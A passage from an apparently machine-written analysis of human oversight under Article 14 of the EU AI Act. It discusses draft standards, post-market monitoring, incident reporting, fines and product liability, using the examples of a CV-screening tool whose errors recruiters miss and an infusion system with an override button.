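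The paper also notes that many hiring tools now rely on another company's language model, and that the developer of a closed model may not reveal enough for the tool's provider to document how the tool produces a score. This makes trials with recruiters more attractive, because they require no access to the model, only realistic applications, known errors and a record of what the recruiters did.

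### How makers of medical devices test users

Medical device makers have long tested their products with users before sale. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process called usability engineering. The manufacturer describes the intended users and where they will work, identifies situations where a mistake could cause harm, and improves the interface through repeated small tests. It then runs a final "summative" evaluation to obtain evidence that people can use the finished interface safely.

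The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detailed advice in its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. Test participants should represent the intended users and should not normally be the manufacturer's employees. They should use the final design in realistic conditions, after as much training as real users would get. The test should cover every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group.

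For the infusion system, a tester would put 15 nurses in a simulated ward, let the system propose a dangerous rate change, and watch whether they found the override in time. If most of them did not, the tester would know within an afternoon. The tester would also ask the nurses why they had struggled, and probably learn that they had looked for the button on the first screen.

This precedent weakens the objection that it is unreasonable to expect a manufacturer to test people before sale. It also shows how to divide responsibility between the maker and the user. IEC 62366-1 covers the risks of normal use, including honest mistakes, but not abnormal use, such as deliberately ignoring the instructions. A provider under Article 14 could likewise be responsible for recruiters who misread a score in good faith, but not for an employer who orders them to accept every score. However, Article 14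 complicates the parallel by expressly covering foreseeable misuse.

Usability validation alone would not be enough, however, because its main purpose is to find problems, not to estimate rates. Even if all 15 nurses reach the button in time, the true share who would fail could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It is also easier to test whether people can find a button than whether they notice that one recommendation in 50 is wrong. A sensible provider of the CV-screening tool would first run a small usability test to check that recruiters understand the screen, and only then pay for a larger trial of error detection.

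### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could settle in practice which file a provider needs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts to public authorities the burden of proving that a system does not conform. The Commission has to review a finished standard before it can be cited in the Official Journal.

Human oversight was originally part of prEN 18229-1, which AESIA still referred to in December 2025, but it now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German edition came out on 7 August 2026 and the public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to the catalogue entry from DIN, Germany's standards institute (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The European standards bodies still have to address the comments and approve a final text before the Commission can begin its review.

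DIN has published the draft's contents list. The right-hand column below gives the likely subject of each clause.

| Clause | Title | Likely subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe | How quickly an overseer has to act, as with the infusion system's 20 seconds |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict | Overseers with too much to check or competing tasks |
| 5.4.2 | Limitations on residual risk | How much risk a provider may leave to measures that the deployer carries out |
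| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias | Point (b) of Article 14(4) |
| 5.7.2 to 5.7.5 | Disregard; Override; Reverse; Safe state transition | Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) |

The last group consists of functional requirements, which suit a design test because an assessor can press the override button and check whether it works. If the whole standard consisted of such requirements, it would support the features reading.

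The clause on testing for automation bias favours the outcome-based reading, since automation bias is a tendency of people and inspecting software cannot reveal it. But "testing" might mean a trial with representative overseers, a forced-error exercise like the Spanish one, or a quiz at the end of a training module. The clause appears to be short, because both clauses on automation bias and the next subject all start on page 21 of the draft. The clauses on remote biometric identification, by comparison, run from page 24 to page 26. There is hardly room for a full trial protocol with sample sizes and pass marks, although the standard could leave those to the provider.

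Much depends on this clause because of the presumption of conformity. Suppose the final standard requires only a quiz, the Official Journal cites it as covering all of Article 14, and a court would adopt the capability reading if asked. A provider could then follow the standard without running a trial and be presumed to comply until an authority proved that ordinary recruiters could not oversee its tool. In practice, the standard would determine which test most providers had to meet.

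ISO/IEC 42105 deals with similar subject matter, but as an international standard it creates no presumption of conformity under the Act. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft of November 2025, open for comment until 16 February 2026, and the draft's title describes it as "guidance" for human oversight of AI systems. European bodies can adopt international standards, but the European Commission says they need new ones where the international text does not match the law, as happened with quality management. A provider that has applied ISO/IEC 42105 can still list it in its technical documentation, because the contents set out in Annex IV include other relevant standards applied.

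### Linking standards to the state of research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people interact with AI. The Act leaves the concept of automation bias to behavioural science, where findings change faster than legislation. A standard that listed approved remedies in 2026 might still recommend a general warning years after experiments had cast doubt on it. If the standard referred to current research instead, a provider relying on that warning would have to consider the evidence against it. Langer and colleagues also want standards to adapt to new findings in psychology and human-computer interaction.

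The proposal would give providers less certainty. Psychological research on explanations, for instance, has produced conflicting findings that a small provider can hardly be expected to resolve. The proposal also fits poorly with the presumption of conformity, since the Commission reviews a fixed text before citing it in the Official Journal. If the content of a standard changed with each new study, providers would benefit from a presumption based on material that the Commission had never reviewed.

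These difficulties are smaller if the reference is to testing methods rather than particular remedies. Researchers disagree about whether confidence displays help, but they disagree much less about whether a trial should report false alarms as well as hits, or whether rare errors are easier to miss. A standard could require providers to use a recognised method and explain any departure from it, and the standards bodies could update the list of methods at fixed intervals.

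The Commission could also clarify the matter in its guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Under the Omnibus, these must now cover deployers' duties under Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15, so the Commission could explain in one document what providers have to test and what they may leave to employers. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act interacts with product legislation, but sets none for these. A provider that wants to sell a CV-screening tool in December 2027 may therefore have to design its trial and choose its own pass mark before either the guidelines or the standard is available.

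## Monitoring, enforcement and liability after a system is on the market

A provider that starts selling the CV-screening tool in December 2027 must then monitor its performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Section 2 requirements, which include Article 14. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose of post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

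### What "continuous compliance" means for a design duty

It is not obvious how a tool that met a design duty when it was sold could later stop complying, because its override button and explanation panel stay the same unless the provider changes them.

Under the features reading, compliance lapses only when a feature disappears or stops working, for example because an update removes the override button from the mobile version. The provider can check this by testing its software after each update, without any data about recruiters.

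Under the capability reading, compliance can lapse even if the product stays the same, because the overseers and their working conditions can change. Suppose the provider ran its trial with experienced recruiters, but two years later most customers assign the work to trainees. The provider needs to know who the overseers are, how they work and what kinds of error the tool now makes. If these no longer match the assumptions behind the trial, the provider may have to repeat it.

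Under an outcome-based test, the monitoring data determine whether the tool complies. If recruiters had to catch at least half of its errors, the tool might comply in March and fail in April. A court would have to decide how long a period to consider and whether to pool the results of different customers, and neither Article 14 nor Article 72 offers guidance on either question.

The performance data collected under Article 72 only "allow the provider to evaluate" compliance, so they are better understood as evidence of it. Supporters of the results reading can point out that linking the data to compliance would be odd if performance in use had no bearing on it. But the same monitoring has to cover every requirement in Section 2, including technical documentation, and a system's performance does not determine whether the provider has drawn that up. Treating the data as evidence fits the capability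 reading well. Under the features reading, most data on how overseers perform would be irrelevant to Article 14, which is a modest point against that reading.

A provider that complied on the day of sale might still be in breach later, depending on how strictly a court interprets the word "continuous". The Commission's draft classification guidelines tie conformity to the moment when the provider markets the system, while Article 72 covers the system's whole lifetime. One way to reconcile them is that the design has to conform at the time of sale, and the provider has to act once it learns that the design no longer conforms. The later breach would then be the failure to correct the problem.

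### The monitoring plan after the Digital Omnibus

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of elements for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. The European Union says this will give providers more flexibility to tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

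Providers must still have a monitoring plan, but a binding list could have made them all collect the same data on oversight, such as how often overseers override the system. A provider that favours the features reading can now write a plan that tracks only the system's accuracy and downtime, and wait to see whether an authority objects.

### Logs and the draft standard on logging

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's own monitoring. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, the same minimum that applies to deployers. The provider of the CV-screening tool may hold all the logs if the tool runs on its servers, but may see none of them if the employer runs the tool on its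 own computers.

Article 12 specifies minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, and these include the identity of the people who verified each match. The Act has no equivalent list for hiring tools, so it does not expressly require a record of how long a recruiter looked at an application or whether she opened the CV.

A harmonised standard could fill this gap. The standards bodies submitted a draft, prEN 18229-1, for public enquiry in May 2026. It covers only logging, now that human oversight has its own draft. Clause 5.5.5 concerns events for post-market monitoring, and clause 5.5.6 concerns events that help the deployer monitor the system. The draft sets requirements for determining which events to log, so providers will probably keep some choice. The only clause heading that mentions human reviewers, 5.6.5, is in the part on biometric systems. Overrides could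 still count as events for post-market monitoring, but a provider that wants to measure oversight should start logging them before the standard is ready.

The draft builds on an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text provides the technical foundations, and the European text adds the link to the Act that creates the presumption of conformity. Neither text was final in June 2026.

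### Which data reveal missed errors

Logs record what recruiters did but not whether they were right. The table compares the data a provider might hope to receive from an employer.

| Data | What they reveal about missed errors | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and final decisions | How often recruiters override the tool | They do not show which decisions were wrong |
| Time stamps | Reviews too quick for anyone to have read the CV | They also monitor employees, who may object |
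| Later performance of people hired | Some applicants whom the tool wrongly recommended | They reveal nothing about rejected applicants |
| Complaints from applicants | A few wrongful rejections | Most applicants have no way of knowing about an error |
| A second review of accepted recommendations | The missed errors themselves | Someone has to pay for it |

The second review is the most useful, and it can be fairly small. Recruiters accepted 9,970 of the tool's recommendations, of which 180 (1.8 per cent) were wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about nine of these errors and take 25 hours to review at three minutes each. If the reviewers found nine, they could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that recruiters had missed between about 80 and 340 errors in total. If they also checked the 30 reversals and found that 20 were justified, the hit rate would be between about 6 and 20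 per cent. That range is wide but far below the 80 per cent that the provider might have measured in a trial. The estimate assumes that the second reviewers are right.

The provider may be unable to get such data. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" but gives the provider no right to demand them. Deployers must inform providers where relevant, but an employer that discovers 180 missed errors has a reason to keep quiet, since rejected applicants could use the finding against it. The provider can reduce this problem through its contracts, for example by making a yearly sample review a condition of the licence.

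Privacy law also limits what an employer can share with the provider. CVs are personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis for receiving them. Checking whether recruiters miss more errors affecting applicants with disabilities may also require health data. The Omnibus exceptionally allows providers and deployers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party receives or gains access to it. An employer that relies on this exception therefore cannot send the records to the provider, although it could presumably send the totals.

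For police systems, the provider's monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data, so the provider of a face-matching system may never learn how often two officers confirmed a false match.

### The CV-screening tool after six months

Suppose the employer reviews all 10,000 recommendations again and tells the provider that its recruiters failed to catch 180 of the 200 errors. The legal significance of this finding depends on whether Article 14 is read as setting a design-based or an outcome-based test.

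| Reading | Meaning of the 180 missed errors | Corrective action under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A prompt to check that the features work, but not a breach | None, unless a feature turns out to be missing or faulty |
| Capability | Evidence of a breach, stronger or weaker depending on the recruiters' working conditions | Required once the provider has reason to think that representative recruiters cannot oversee the tool |
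| Results | A breach, if a 10 per cent hit rate is too low | Required immediately |

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a system is not in conformity must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. They must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

"Reason to consider" requires less than proof. Under the capability reading, whether the employer's figures are enough depends on what else the provider knows. If representative recruiters caught 160 of 200 errors in the provider's trial, and the provider learns that this employer allows ten seconds per application, it can plausibly attribute the employer's low hit rate to the time limit rather than the design. A provider that never ran a trial has no such explanation, and with a hit rate as low as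 10 per cent, it would be hard for it to deny that it had reason to suspect the tool.

The provider could first warn customers about the errors recruiters tend to miss. It could then rewrite the misleading explanation of the confidence score, display the tool's known weaknesses on screen, and test the new version on recruiters. A recall would be excessive if these changes worked. Under the results reading, the provider might have to disable the tool for one badly run employer while the same version still complied elsewhere.

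Article 20 also covers systems that present a risk as defined in the Act's market surveillance rules. Once the provider becomes aware of the risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities. It must tell them about "the nature of the non-compliance", so the drafters probably had defective systems in mind. But the duty to investigate applies even if no one has yet established a breach.

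### Separating the product's faults from the deployer's

A provider with several customers can compare them. The pattern of missed errors often suggests where the fault lies.

| Pattern | More likely source |
|---|---|
| Recruiters miss most errors at every employer, even with three minutes per application | The product |
| Recruiters miss most errors only where employers allow ten seconds, contrary to the instructions | The deployer |
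| The hit rate falls at every employer after an update | The product |
| Recruiters notice errors, but a manager tells them not to override | The deployer |

The comparison is inconclusive because employers that allow more time may also hire better recruiters. To check, the provider could plant the same 200 errors in a new trial and randomly assign representative recruiters either ten seconds or three minutes per application. If those with ten seconds catch 20 errors and those with three minutes catch 150, time pressure explains most of the difference.

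This result would not necessarily clear the provider, because monitoring also affects which working conditions the provider can foresee. In 2027 it might plausibly claim that it did not expect such rushed reviews, but it could no longer do so after a year of data showing that 15 of its 20 customers allow only ten seconds per review. It would then have to adapt the design, for example by drawing attention to the few applications most likely to contain an error, or stop supplying customers who rush reviews in this way.

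Both parties can also be at fault, for example when an employer ignores the required review time and the provider's explanations would have misled recruiters no matter how much time they had.

### When missed errors become a serious incident

Providers must also report some failures of oversight to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, they must report a serious incident no later than 15 days after they or, where applicable, the deployer become aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

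An infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits this to infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The provider would probably not have to report the 180 missed errors if they were scattered among all applicants, but might have to if most were wrongful rejections of women. The draft does not specify how many people must be affected for an infringement to be "large scale", and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vague.

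An AI system can still count as an indirect cause of harm when a human makes the final decision. In another of the European Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, which leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a provider might argue that this covers users' failure to notice the system's errors. That argument is weak where recruiters relied too much on the tool, because Article 14 mentions automation bias, so the error is expected. It is stronger where an employer ordered its staff to accept all of the tool's outputs.

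The AI Act requires providers of medical devices such as the infusion system to report only infringements of fundamental rights. They report injuries and deaths under the Medical Device Regulation, whose definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". An example would be a nurse who cannot reach the override button in time. Device law therefore already treats some human errors as problems with the product.

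The reporting rules can conflict with the pressure to fix a problem quickly. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft mentions software updates and overwritten data as possible alterations. The provider of the CV-screening tool should therefore notify the authority and preserve the old version and its logs before it releases a new interface.

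The Commission had to issue this guidance by August 2025 but published a draft for consultation that September. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), still lists it as a draft and gives 2 December 2027 as the date when incident reporting begins for Annex III systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 instead. The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The difference between the dates therefore matters little in practice, because there are no high-risk systems to report on until those rules apply.

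### Fines and supervision

Laux and Ruschemeier trace how a provider could be fined for failing to make overseers aware of automation bias. The failure would breach Article 14(4)(b), and therefore the provider's general duty of compliance under Article 16(a), which carries a penalty under Article 99(4)(a). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers that breach Article 26 face the same maximum.

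For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine has fallen from €15 million to €3 million.

Missed errors can affect the size of a fine under every reading. Authorities setting the amount consider factors such as the consequences of the infringement, the number of people affected, whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did to limit the harm. If a provider left out the override button, the breach would be the missing feature, but 180 uncorrected errors would make it more serious. Under the results reading, the errors themselves would be the breach, and an authority would be fining the provider for falling short of a hit rate that the Act does not state.

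National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A language-model company that sells its own CV-screening tool answers to the AI Office, while a vendor that builds on another company's model answers to a national authority. The AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also accept binding commitments, such as a provider's commitment to redesign its interface and test it on recruiters, and close the case without deciding what "effectively overseen" means.

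### Proving automation bias

An authority that accuses a provider of failing to address automation bias needs evidence that the bias occurred or was likely to occur. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that legal proceedings tend to focus on a particular failure, but one decision will rarely be enough to establish a psychological bias, which usually requires many data points.

Suppose a recruiter accepts a wrong recommendation to reject a qualified welder. She may have relied too much on the tool or misread the CV, or she might have rejected him even without the recommendation. Separating these explanations requires knowing what recruiters would have done without the tool. Suppose they would have made 60 of the 180 mistakes anyway. The tool's recommendations then account for the other 120, or two out of three, but no one can tell from the logs whether the welder's rejection was one of them, so even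 strong evidence about the group can leave the cause of a single decision uncertain.

Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment could provide evidence about the group, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider this likely to be prohibitively expensive for legal proceedings. Standardised tests for automation bias might one day reduce the cost, though Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Implicit Association Test, which aims to measure unconscious bias, as a warning. Psychologists still debate how well it predicts behaviour, and courts may give such tests little weight. A provider that ran a trial before sale would already have some of the necessary evidence.

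Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only viable method for now. A psychologist could review the overseers' working conditions, what they were told about automation bias, and the time stamps of their decisions. Technical documentation and logs therefore matter even if nobody has recorded a missed error.

Time stamps are useful but easy to misread. If a recruiter approved 300 recommendations in 50 minutes, she spent an average of ten seconds on each and can hardly have read the CVs. But a quick decision may be sensible when an applicant lacks a licence that the law requires, and a screen that stayed open for ten minutes may only mean that she was away from her desk. An expert could learn more by checking whether she opened the CV and whether she spent longer on recommendations with a low confidence score. Very short reviews also tend to be better evidence about the employer's staffing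 than about the provider's interface.

Experts may disagree, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Court of Justice is reluctant to find facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In earlier cases involving scientific uncertainty, it considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. If a provider's only evidence is a report by its own staff, the Court may therefore find it less persuasive than an independent study.

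### Claims for damages

Fines go to public authorities, so an injured person needs another legal route to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member States must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

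The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 10 of the Directive, the court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act could plausibly trigger the presumption too, because that article is meant to reduce risks to health and safety.

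Suppose the infusion system proposes a dangerous dose, the nurse cannot reach the override in time, and the patient is injured. Under the capability reading, the patient's lawyer could use a trial with other nurses to show that most of them would also have been too slow. If the court accepted that this breached Article 14, it would presume that the system was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury was typical of such a defect. The manufacturer could try to rebut both presumptions.

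Under a strict features reading, the system complies and the patient cannot use this presumption. Under the Directive's general test, she could still win by showing that the system did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the same trial would help her do so. The choice of reading therefore affects how hard the claim is to prove more than whether it can succeed. A results reading would help claimants most, because poor results at a hospital might establish the breach even if the hospital's staffing was the main cause.

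The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the nurse was also careless, because the Directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's contribution to the damage. The causes of a missed error therefore matter less to the patient than to the authority. The manufacturer may still be able to recover some of the compensation from the hospital.

The Directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claim is plausible, subject to limits such as the protection of trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. An injured patient's lawyer could therefore obtain trial reports and monitoring data on missed errors. This might tempt a provider to collect less data, but doing so would risk breaching Article 72.

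For some years, the presumption will not help every claimant. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of Article 14 if the infusion system was sold in 2027, before the article applies to medical devices, or if it is an older model that remains exempt.

A more lasting limit is the types of harm the Directive covers. It compensates individuals for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic losses do not support a claim by themselves. An applicant whom the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects has usually lost the chance of a job and its salary, so the Directive will rarely help her, however Article 14 is read.

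A rejected job applicant would have to rely on other rules, such as discrimination law or national rules on fault. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Whether Article 14 sets a design-based or an outcome-based test could still matter in some countries. In German law, for example, a person can claim damages for the breach of a statute intended to protect others. If German courts treated Article 14 as such a statute, the applicant would have to show what the provider owed her, and she could use as evidence a user trial in which most recruiters missed the same error.
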